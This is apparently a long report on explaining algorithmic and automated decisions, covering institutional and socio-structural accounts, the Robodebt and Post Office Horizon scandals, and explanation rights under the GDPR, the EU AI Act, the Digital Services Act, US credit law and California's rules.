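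Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate in the laboratory, roughly as good as a human. Its developers had trained it on sharp, well-lit and centred photographs, but photographs from clinics were often blurred, dark or off-centre. The system read these badly or not at all, which made extra work for the nurses.

Doctors were puzzled that a model linked asthma to surviving pneumonia. Theunissen and Browning think the doctors needed to know that the model's predictions depended on each patient getting the care they would normally get. A list of features would not have helped, because asthma would just have appeared near the top.

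In what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation, a hospital or developer would tell doctors what the system is for, which patients it works on, how clinicians helped design it, which value judgements went into its thresholds and when its next audit is due. Audits matter because conditions change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals predicted which patients would deteriorate using a program from the software company Epic that nobody had independently tested. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later the program was still the same, although the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed.

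They also describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have more chemotherapy because a program predicted that this would make a recurrence less likely. The doctors could not say how developers had trained the program, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. She therefore had little to weigh against the misery of another round.

A weakness of the proposal is that it aims to give doctors grounds for relying on a system, which is also the aim of a company selling the system. The company could describe its consultations with clinicians at length without having learned anything from them. Doctors would need outside audits to find out whether it had.

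### Causes outside the organisation

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, extend the explanation further, to the society that supplies a model's data. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She wrote an original and thoughtful paper, but that does not fully explain her grade, because under the teacher's rule her paper also had to be better than everyone else's.

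Their main example with a model is an imaginary one that ranks candidates for senior jobs and prefers men. A feature attribution might say that one man's ten years of leadership added 0.4 to his score, while one woman's seven years added 0.2. An auditor then finds that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a long career break. In the example, 40% of the women have had such breaks, lasting 2.5 years on average, compared with 10% of the men, whose breaks average one year. Averaged over everyone in each group, the deduction is

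women: 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10

men: 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The same rule therefore disadvantages women ten times as much as men. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the difference to the expectation that women will look after children. They call this a socio-structural explanation and give a similar one for the health-care tool that predicted cost instead of illness.

The lender would have to produce a study of why some groups tend to have characteristics that lower their scores. Its formula lowers a score as much for four fewer years at an address as for a missed payment. If landlords in one district offer only short leases, reliable people who live there will still get lower scores. An applicant could learn the weight on years at an address without learning how short leases affect scores in the district.

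Such a study needs its own evidence. Smart and Kasirzadeh take three rival explanations of why women earn less than men from the philosopher Sally Haslanger: biology, individual choice and social structure. The figures on career breaks fit more than one of them. The company can calculate that its deduction hurts women without knowing which explanation is right, but it may need to know before deciding what to change. Smart and Kasirzadeh admit that this takes sociological knowledge many engineers lack, and that such explanations are not useful in every case.

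### Keeping records of the whole decision

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh start from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge who reviews such a decision asks whether the right person made it, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and avoided bias, but not usually whether it was correct. Cobbe and her co-authors would extend this way of reviewing decisions, though not the legal standards, to automated decisions in companies as well as government. The organisation would have to keep records from the time it first considered a system.

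| Stage | Records the lender would keep |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted an automated score, what the score replaced, what risks it foresaw and what it agreed with suppliers |
| Model building | Where the loan data came from, which proxies it chose and why, which models it rejected and how it tested the final one |
| Decision-making | What went into the model and came out, what the employee saw and did, and how the lender told the applicant |
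| Investigation | Who audited the system, what they found and what the lender changed |

The records must include what staff actually did, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. Cobbe and colleagues think some gaps in the records arise by accident, when nobody realises that a meeting or a manual will matter later. They want organisations to keep only what the likely reviewer needs, in a form that reviewer can understand, because a huge archive can make problems hard to find and endanger people's privacy.

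This is the most practical of the proposals, and a regulator could start asking for such records now. But the lender would have to judge what is relevant before it knows what people will complain about. Cobbe and colleagues also concede that the records would not cover the lender's business model or the power it gains from automation.

### Who will read the documents?

Kemper and Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom?* (2019) that disclosure achieves nothing unless a critical audience takes an interest in it. The British government published the full workings of its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. The developers noticed that very few people opened the documentation. They also felt that people challenged the results less once the model was open, apparently because openness made it seem trustworthy.

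Expert reviewers can be uncritical in a different way. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model. The office was well qualified because it used the same type of model, but this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type was suitable. Even one of Pensim2's own developers told Kolkman that they had no idea how colleagues had derived some of the model's numbers.

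Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort applications for visitor visas and, in some cases, to approve applicants' eligibility. The department has published the kind of documents that institutional accounts call for: an impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council. It also kept a simple type of model because a more complex one would have been harder to explain. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department does not tell them the program's rules.

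Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with 3,227 posts from immigration forums on Reddit. In the roughly 5% that dealt with visitor visas, applicants traded guesses about how much money to show, how long they would wait and whether an American visa would help. One wrote that an officer had refused a transit visa to a friend with a four-hour layover because of his finances. The friend had declared C$1,500. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but an earlier application for them had failed. The department's assessment had rated the program's effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none.

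Das and colleagues do not treat these posts as representative. Officers made the refusals, so the man with the layover could not have learned what he had done wrong from a better account of the program. He needed to know how officers judge a traveller's finances, which supports the view that the explanation lies in the institution. But applicants were still guessing after the department had published an assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it.

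### Dependence on experts

Experts can read the documents for ordinary readers who cannot use them, but Pamuk thinks this creates a new problem. Governments often hire these experts from the companies that build such systems, and the experts choose what to simplify, what to stress and what counts as bias. Citizens who depended on officials now also depend on contractors, whom they cannot vote out.

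Telling people what to change can also make them dependent. Pamuk imagines parents who learn from a child-protection algorithm that they could keep their child if they moved house or entered treatment. They would hardly dare to refuse, and they could not question the connection between the advice and the risk to the child.

Pamuk gives a real example of openness from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores the risk to children whom callers report to its welfare office. The county published its methods and much of its data, and paid for outside evaluations. The evaluators found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the scores. Pamuk objects that the dispute has stayed among experts, because county officials never defended their aims and compromises to the families affected.

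Pamuk wants officials to explain publicly what a system tries to optimise, how well it does so and who gains or loses. Her best example is the formula that Britain's government used to assign A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled the exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years. People could then connect the unfair results with the choices behind them, and after protests two senior officials left their posts. The explanation probably helped people to assign blame, but students could see without it that something was wrong, because they had all received their grades together.

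### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of all these proposals because its central rule was simple. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared welfare payments with tax records to find people who might have been overpaid. The correct payment depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a year. If recipients did not supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

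Take a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 without losing anything, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents:

benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100)

A casual worker stays on an employer's books all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. The worker earns $2,000 in each of those fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13, the worker earns nothing and claims the full benefit. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

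| In the 13 fortnights on benefits | True earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Total benefit due | $7,800 | $1,950 |
| Benefit paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing, yet receives a demand for $5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

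A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated in this way might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless said that no change in the law was needed. The Commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

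More warnings followed from 2017, when members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began ruling in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government neither appealed against them nor changed its method. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law did not support the practice, and the department never asked the firm to finish it. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

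By 2017 journalists, welfare lawyers and a Senate committee were discussing the averaging in public. As with BOSCO, anyone who compared the rule with the law could find the fault. A critical audience therefore had a correct explanation of the scheme for more than two years before it ended. Kemper and Kolkman are right that disclosure needs such an audience, but this one could not compel the government to act.

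The government also had records, including the 2014 advice, which the Commission could use because it had the power to demand documents and question officials. Better records of the kind Cobbe and colleagues describe might have helped the Ombudsman earlier, if officials had handed them over. The unfinished draft shows how an organisation can also avoid recording an awkward conclusion.

### Horizon

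Unlike Robodebt's software, which carried out the policy that officials had chosen, the British Post Office's Horizon software was faulty. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of which the Post Office itself had brought.

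Fujitsu's support staff knew that Horizon had errors and kept a log of them. One fault, named after a branch in Falkirk, lasted from 2000 to 2006. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss another, which had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that revealing it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. Meanwhile, helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems.

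In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about faults and left them out of his evidence. People convicted with the help of that evidence did not learn of the advice until 2020. Sir Wyn Williams, who leads the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

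The courts made it hard for subpostmasters to prove that Horizon had caused their losses. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed the requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The evidence was in Fujitsu's logs, which defendants usually could not see and often did not know about. In a civil case in 2007, Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who could not afford a lawyer, argued that Horizon had created his losses. The judge held that the losses were real. Castleton had to repay about £26,000 and faced legal costs of about £321,000.

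In 2019, after some 550 subpostmasters had sued together, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon had not been "remotely robust", that its faults had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. Experts for both sides had studied Fujitsu's error log and thousands of incident reports. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

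A software fault explains why a branch's accounts were wrong, but not how a subpostmaster ended up in prison. That also depended on the Post Office being the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, on its supplier holding the evidence, and on the courts trusting computers by default.

### Simple systems and learned ones

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon learned its rules from data, so neither shows what happens when nobody can read the rule. They are still relevant to AI because they separate the problem of unreadable rules from the problem of institutions that ignore explanations, and the two usually occur together. The government continued Robodebt for years after critics had correctly explained its division by 26, so inscrutable models are not the only obstacle to accountability. Officials could also ignore a perfect explanation of a neural network.

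We cannot tell from these cases how much harder an inscrutable model would make it to explain what went wrong. Robodebt's critics worked out the averaging for themselves, while critics of a neural network might have needed years to find an equally clear fault. Both scandals are also known mainly through inquiries and lawsuits into what organisations had done, which were always likely to find institutional causes.

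### Where does the context end?

An account of Robodebt could begin with the income averaging, the legal advice, the government's wish to save money or a long history of suspicion of people on welfare. The idea of context gives no rule for where an investigator should stop. A department could exploit this by publishing a lot of background and little about the decision.

Code has a similar problem, since a program calls other programs and depends on data from elsewhere. In both cases, how far the explanation should extend depends on the question. A tribunal deciding whether one person owes money needs the rule, the person's true earnings and the law. A royal commission asking why the scheme lasted four years needs the legal advice and the minutes of meetings. Cobbe and colleagues account for this by proposing to match the records to the body that will review them. This helps courts more than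 members of the public, who may have to guess which document matters before they can ask for it.

Another worry is that a longer list of causes leaves nobody responsible. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, return to the problem of "many hands", which Nissenbaum warned about in 1996. When a lender's system harms someone, the people who chose the data, trained the model, supplied its components and set the cut-off can blame one another. Machine learning makes the problem worse because developers often build on models that other companies have trained.

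Cooper and colleagues think such harms are difficult but possible to trace. They add that a court or regulator can hold someone, such as the head of a department, accountable because of their position, without proving that they personally caused the harm. The Robodebt Commission named ministers and senior officials. In 2024 Australia's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had already left. The institutional account identified responsible people in this case, although few faced serious consequences.

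Institutional accounts may also excuse bad engineering. If a company blames every failure on its culture, nobody may look for the faulty line of code. Cooper and colleagues describe how developers avoid blame by treating "bugs" as inevitable, and they think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. The makers of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94% can describe any missed cancer as part of the expected 6% error, even if they trained the model carelessly.

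People can also shift blame from the organisation to the computer. The name "Robodebt" suggests that a robot raised the debts, although officials chose the rule and kept it after lawyers had questioned it. In the Horizon case, the subpostmasters needed technical evidence to show that the shortfalls were false, and internal documents to show who had known they might be false.

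## What does the law require to be explained?

Defendants in the Horizon cases could not see Fujitsu's error log, and people BOSCO rejected received no reasons. Several laws now require organisations to explain automated decisions, but they differ in what must be explained and who can demand it. Hardly any entitle the affected person to the source code.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

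An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, so CK asked for it. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

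The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain more, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed:

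- the personal data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave to each fact about her
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

For the applicant the lender refused, the first three items would be the three facts, the formula with its four weights, and how much each fact raised or lowered the score. The Vienna court thought that without such details a company could send false information unnoticed. It asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR required companies to provide these details.

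### The procedure and principles actually applied

Until this case, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result. It reasoned that the GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

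The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The organisation can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for giving no explanation.

The judges rejected the formula as an explanation because people would not understand it. That objection is weaker for the lender's three inputs and four weights, which many applicants could follow with a little help. The ruling only prevents a company from fulfilling its duty to the applicant by sending a formula. Experts and courts could still examine one.

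The words "actually applied" exclude respectable reasons that played no part in the decision. If a lender's letter cites employment stability but the model does not use it, the letter breaks the law even if it is clear. In CK's case, the agency had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that lost her the contract.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. Such a statement is optional, and a single one may not be enough. For example, "With an income of 48 thousand you would have got the loan" does not reveal that the lender also counted missed payments. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit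 assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that they must understand how the organisation used those data.

The ruling covers design in much less detail. It is doubtful whether "principles" would cover the lender's reasons for drawing the line at 0.5. Górski criticises this approach for focusing on the algorithm and neglecting the decision's social setting. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the GDPR could be read more generously, so that people may be entitled to any evidence that helps them understand the decision-making process, not just the output of current explanation methods.

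### Who decides what is a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender's weights could easily qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if granting it would endanger a company's trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

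This takes the decision about what to disclose away from the company, which has an interest in calling everything secret. It also lets an official compare the explanation with the system, though the official needs enough technical skill to notice a misleading answer. CK may still have to rely on what the official tells her. Since the authority must balance the interests case by case, a second applicant might have to go through the same dispute.

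American courts have sometimes accepted more secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had looked at his COMPAS score and he could not find out how the program weighed its inputs. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers about himself and that the judge had other grounds for it. The court also required a written warning about the program's limits in future cases. Its ruling left Loomis able to correct factual errors but not to dispute how the program weighed accurate facts. Judges in New Jersey and Spain later ordered access to code in other cases.

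### Decisions that involve a person

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. A credit agency could therefore say that it only computes a score, while the lender says that one of its employees made the decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

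If an employee really does weigh the score against other evidence, these rules may still not apply to the decision. For loans, a newer law, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, covers this case. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to a clear explanation whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, and lets them ask for a human review.

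Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can demand that the organisation using the system provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). The lender would have to say, for example, that an employee saw the score, that she could have overruled it, and that she refused the loan because of the missed payments.

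This right comes closer than any other European right to requiring an explanation of the deployment context. It applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR remains the main source of that right for fully automated decisions.

### When the AI Act's rules begin

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use until the end of 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed most rules on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies had published only one of them by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

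| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for existing high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

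The amendment did not change the date when Article 86 applies, because the article belongs to a different chapter. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet. A lender that receives a request today can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

The gap is longer for high-risk systems already in use before the new rules start, because the Act covers them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts the organisations that use these systems from Article 86. A private lender could start using its formula in November 2027, leave the design alone and never have to give anyone this explanation, although the GDPR and the consumer credit rules would still apply. Training the formula on new loans might change the weight on missed payments from −0.8 to −0.3, but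 it is unclear whether this would count as a change of design.

### Documents first, source code last

The AI Act also requires explanations that applicants will never see. Under Article 11, the company that develops a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and the items resemble the questions Kroll wanted outsiders to ask.

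| Required by Annex IV | What the lender would write |
|---|---|
| The general logic of the system | How the formula turns three facts into a probability |
| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | Why it uses years at an address, and which borrowers it had in mind |
| What the system is meant to optimise | Accurate prediction of repayment |
| The origin and selection of the training data | Which past loans it used, and from which branches |
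| Test methods and results | How often borrowers with a predicted probability of 0.7 did repay |
| Measures for human oversight | How an employee can interpret and overrule a score |

The reader is a regulator or, for some systems, an independent assessor. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. Many lenders would be small enough to use the simplified form.

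Article 74 gives the authorities full access to this documentation and to the data used for training and testing, as far as their task requires. Under Article 74(13), they can see the source code only if they give reasons and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

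This order makes sense for the lender, because its code reveals less than its weights, its data and its reasons for the cut-off. It would have worked badly for New York's DNA program, whose documents left out the step that dropped evidence. An authority that trusted those documents and ran some ordinary tests might have found these checks sufficient and never asked for the code. How well the order works will depend largely on how much suspicion an authority needs before it calls the other checks insufficient.

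Article 74 lists documents, data and source code but not the trained model. Annex VII lets independent assessors examine a trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort. Under the AI Act, however, biometric systems such as face recognition are the only Annex III uses that currently involve such assessors. The lender would therefore assess its own system, and an authority that wanted the model's weights would probably have to rely on more general powers to demand technical information.

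The 2026 amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers. The Office can order companies to explain their AI systems and give it access to them, question staff during inspections, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions, and systems that form part of a very large online platform. X's recommender, which uses labels from Grok, appears to fall into the second group. The powers do not cover the lender, because national financial supervisors remain responsible for lenders.

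### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the same recommender system differently to users, regulators and researchers. Under Article 27, platforms must state in plain language which main parameters determine what users see and why some matter more than others. X could comply by explaining that it predicts how a user will react to a post and counts some reactions more than others, without publishing the exact weights, such as 5.0 for replies.

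Regulators can demand much more from platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(3) requires them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms on request. The Commission could therefore ask X about each of the 13 dead-ends that Bekavac and Mayer found, including the ranking weights that appeared as zeros in the code and the instructions Grok follows when labelling posts.

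Article 40(4) gives approved researchers access to data they need to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. Bekavac and Mayer observe that the law neither names source code nor excludes it. A user who only wants to know why X hid her post cannot use this route. If X restricted the post for breaking its rules, she can demand a statement of reasons under Article 17, which must mention any use of automated tools. If the post only ranked low, she has little more than the general description that Article 27 requires.

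### American credit notices

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it does have a rule for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

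The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that a lender using a scoring system select its reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed have an average income of 28 thousand, two years at their address and one missed payment, which gives z = 0. The refused applicant has an income of 30 thousand, one year at their address and two missed payments.

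| Input | Against the average of all applicants | Against applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Years at the address | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Missed payments | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The letter could give low income as a reason under the first method but not under the second, because the applicant earns slightly more than people who passed. The commentary allows both methods. The notice is therefore a feature attribution without the numbers, and it has the same problem that someone has to choose the comparison.

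The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the rule to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that if the real reason is not on the Bureau's sample form, a lender may not pick the closest one listed. The circulars only interpret the law, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the Bureau changed its guidance.

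The American notice is less demanding than the European ruling, but lenders must send it, or offer to, without waiting for a complaint, and they have done so for decades. CK, by contrast, had to complain to an authority and later go to court.

### California's rules

California's privacy agency completed broader rules in September 2025, and businesses must follow the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or finance. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and how it works, and must usually let them opt out or appeal to a human.

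Afterwards, people can ask what the business used the technology for, how it processed their data to produce an output about them, and what part the output played in the decision. The last item resembles Article 86 of the AI Act. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, and unlike the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, the rules do not require it to give the disputed information to a judge or an authority to weigh the competing interests.

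California's rules on automated decisions may do little for borrowers. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what banks collect for loans. A company can also avoid the rules by giving a qualified employee real authority over the result. This may be good for applicants, but they may get less explanation than they would if no person were involved.

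### Trade agreements that protect source code

A government that wants to require access to code may also have to consider its trade agreements. Software companies have long feared that governments would demand their code as a condition of selling in a country and then pass it to local competitors, so several agreements since the 2010s have restricted such demands.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Main exceptions |
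|---|---|---|
| Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP), in force since 2018 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, sale or use | Software for critical infrastructure, commercial contracts, and changes to code needed to comply with the law |
| United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, sale or use | Access by a regulator or court for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, with protection against disclosure |
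| EU and United Kingdom, provisionally applied from 2021 | Source code of software owned by someone from the other side | Courts, competition authorities, regulators of online safety, and general public-interest exceptions |

Under the USMCA, a court could order a Canadian company to show an American defendant the code of its DNA software. A city could also require access to code in its contracts, because the agreement's digital chapter does not apply to government purchasing. Requiring every foreign lender to deposit its scoring code with a regulator before doing business would be much riskier, because disclosure would be a condition of using the software rather than part of a specific investigation.

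In *Algorithms Off-Limits?* (2022), the legal scholar Kristina Irion warns that such clauses could obstruct external audits of algorithms. Routine audits are the difficult case because they look for faults nobody yet suspects. Defenders of the clauses answer that the exceptions leave regulators with what they need. That is persuasive for investigations and lawsuits, but a regulator with a new idea would have to check whether an exception written years earlier covers it.

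The clauses probably matter less for trained models than for hand-written programs. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps and protects it only as expressed in source code. The lender's weights are in a separate data file, so a regulator could argue that the clause does not protect them. Governments also disagree about how much protection to give. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source code clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators published in 2024 has no such clause.

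### Explaining to individuals or to the public

Under most of these laws, an explanation goes either to one affected person or to an authority that must keep it confidential. Two groups of critics object that this leaves out the public.

In *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023), Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada argue that AI systems are secret partly because the law protects the companies behind them, and that the draft AI Act did too little to change this. Under the draft, regulators and professional users would receive detailed information, while citizens and journalists would receive very little. The final Act added the individual right in Article 86, but the technical documentation is still confidential.

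The 2026 amendment gives their criticism some further support. Companies must enter high-risk systems in a public database, along with systems in the same fields that they consider exempt. The original Act also required them to publish a short summary of why they considered a system exempt, but the European Parliament and Council have deleted that requirement. Outsiders can still see that a company considers its system exempt, but will find it harder to dispute the reason.

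Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Access to Algorithms* (2020) concerns American governments, which often buy software from private companies and then refuse to disclose how it works. She argues that lawyers have neglected freedom of information laws, which let anyone request records without having been harmed. An individual's right to reasons helps only if someone notices a bad decision and has the means to challenge it, and even a successful challenge may fix only one case.

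Individual rights sometimes produce public results. CK wanted a phone contract, and her case established a right for everyone in the EU. Confidential access also gives regulators material that companies would fight much harder to withhold from the public, and it does not help people cheat, as publication can. Freedom of information laws mostly do not cover private lenders. Confidential access is also compatible with publication. The Digital Services Act gives authorities and researchers confidential access and requires the largest platforms to publish audit reports.

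This reply is weaker when a public body uses the system. CK's case established a right but did not reveal whether the agency had made the same mistake with thousands of other people. An investigation of the agency's scores could have shown that. Citizens also have to judge the government's policy, not only their own cases, and they need published information to do so. Civio obtained BOSCO's documents through a freedom of information request, not through the rights of any one applicant.

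| Law | Who receives the explanation | Level | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The affected person | Behaviour and the procedure applied | Solely automated decisions; an authority or court weighs trade secrets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Deployment context and main elements of the decision | High-risk systems; many existing systems exempt |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and some independent assessors | Design, data and tests | Confidential; simplified for smaller firms |
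| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Authorities | Source code | Only if necessary and other checks are exhausted or insufficient |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users | Main parameters | General description, not one ranking |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(3) | Regulators | Design, logic, functioning and testing | Very large platforms and search engines |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | Principal reasons | No account of how or why a factor counted |
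| California's rules | The affected person | Logic and use of the output | Trade secrets; much financial data exempt |

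## Who needs which explanation, and does it help them?

Under European law, different people already get different explanations. An applicant who is refused can ask which facts counted in the decision, a supervisory authority can read the design documents, and hardly anyone sees the source code. Some researchers defend this kind of division on principle, arguing that the right level of explanation depends on who is asking and what they must do with the answer.

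Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to recognise a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not seen the cyclist, so that she can take over. After a crash, an engineer needs a detailed record of everything the car's systems did. Neither could use the other's explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues similarly think that a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation would justify handing over source code, but that it may be of little value elsewhere. They consider an explanation worthwhile only if its benefits to society exceed its costs, such as storing a log of every decision.

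### Matching questions to roles

The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is opaque only to particular people, those who lack the knowledge they need. His main example is a bank's system for assessing loan risk. He takes a list of the roles around such a system from earlier research and matches each role to one of four questions based on Marr's levels: what the system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware.

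| Role | Person | Main question | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The employee who enters the applicant's details | What | That the date of birth starts with the year |
| Executor | The employee who decides on the loan | Why | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why | Which facts led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | A past borrower whose records trained the system | Why | Which personal information the bank holds |
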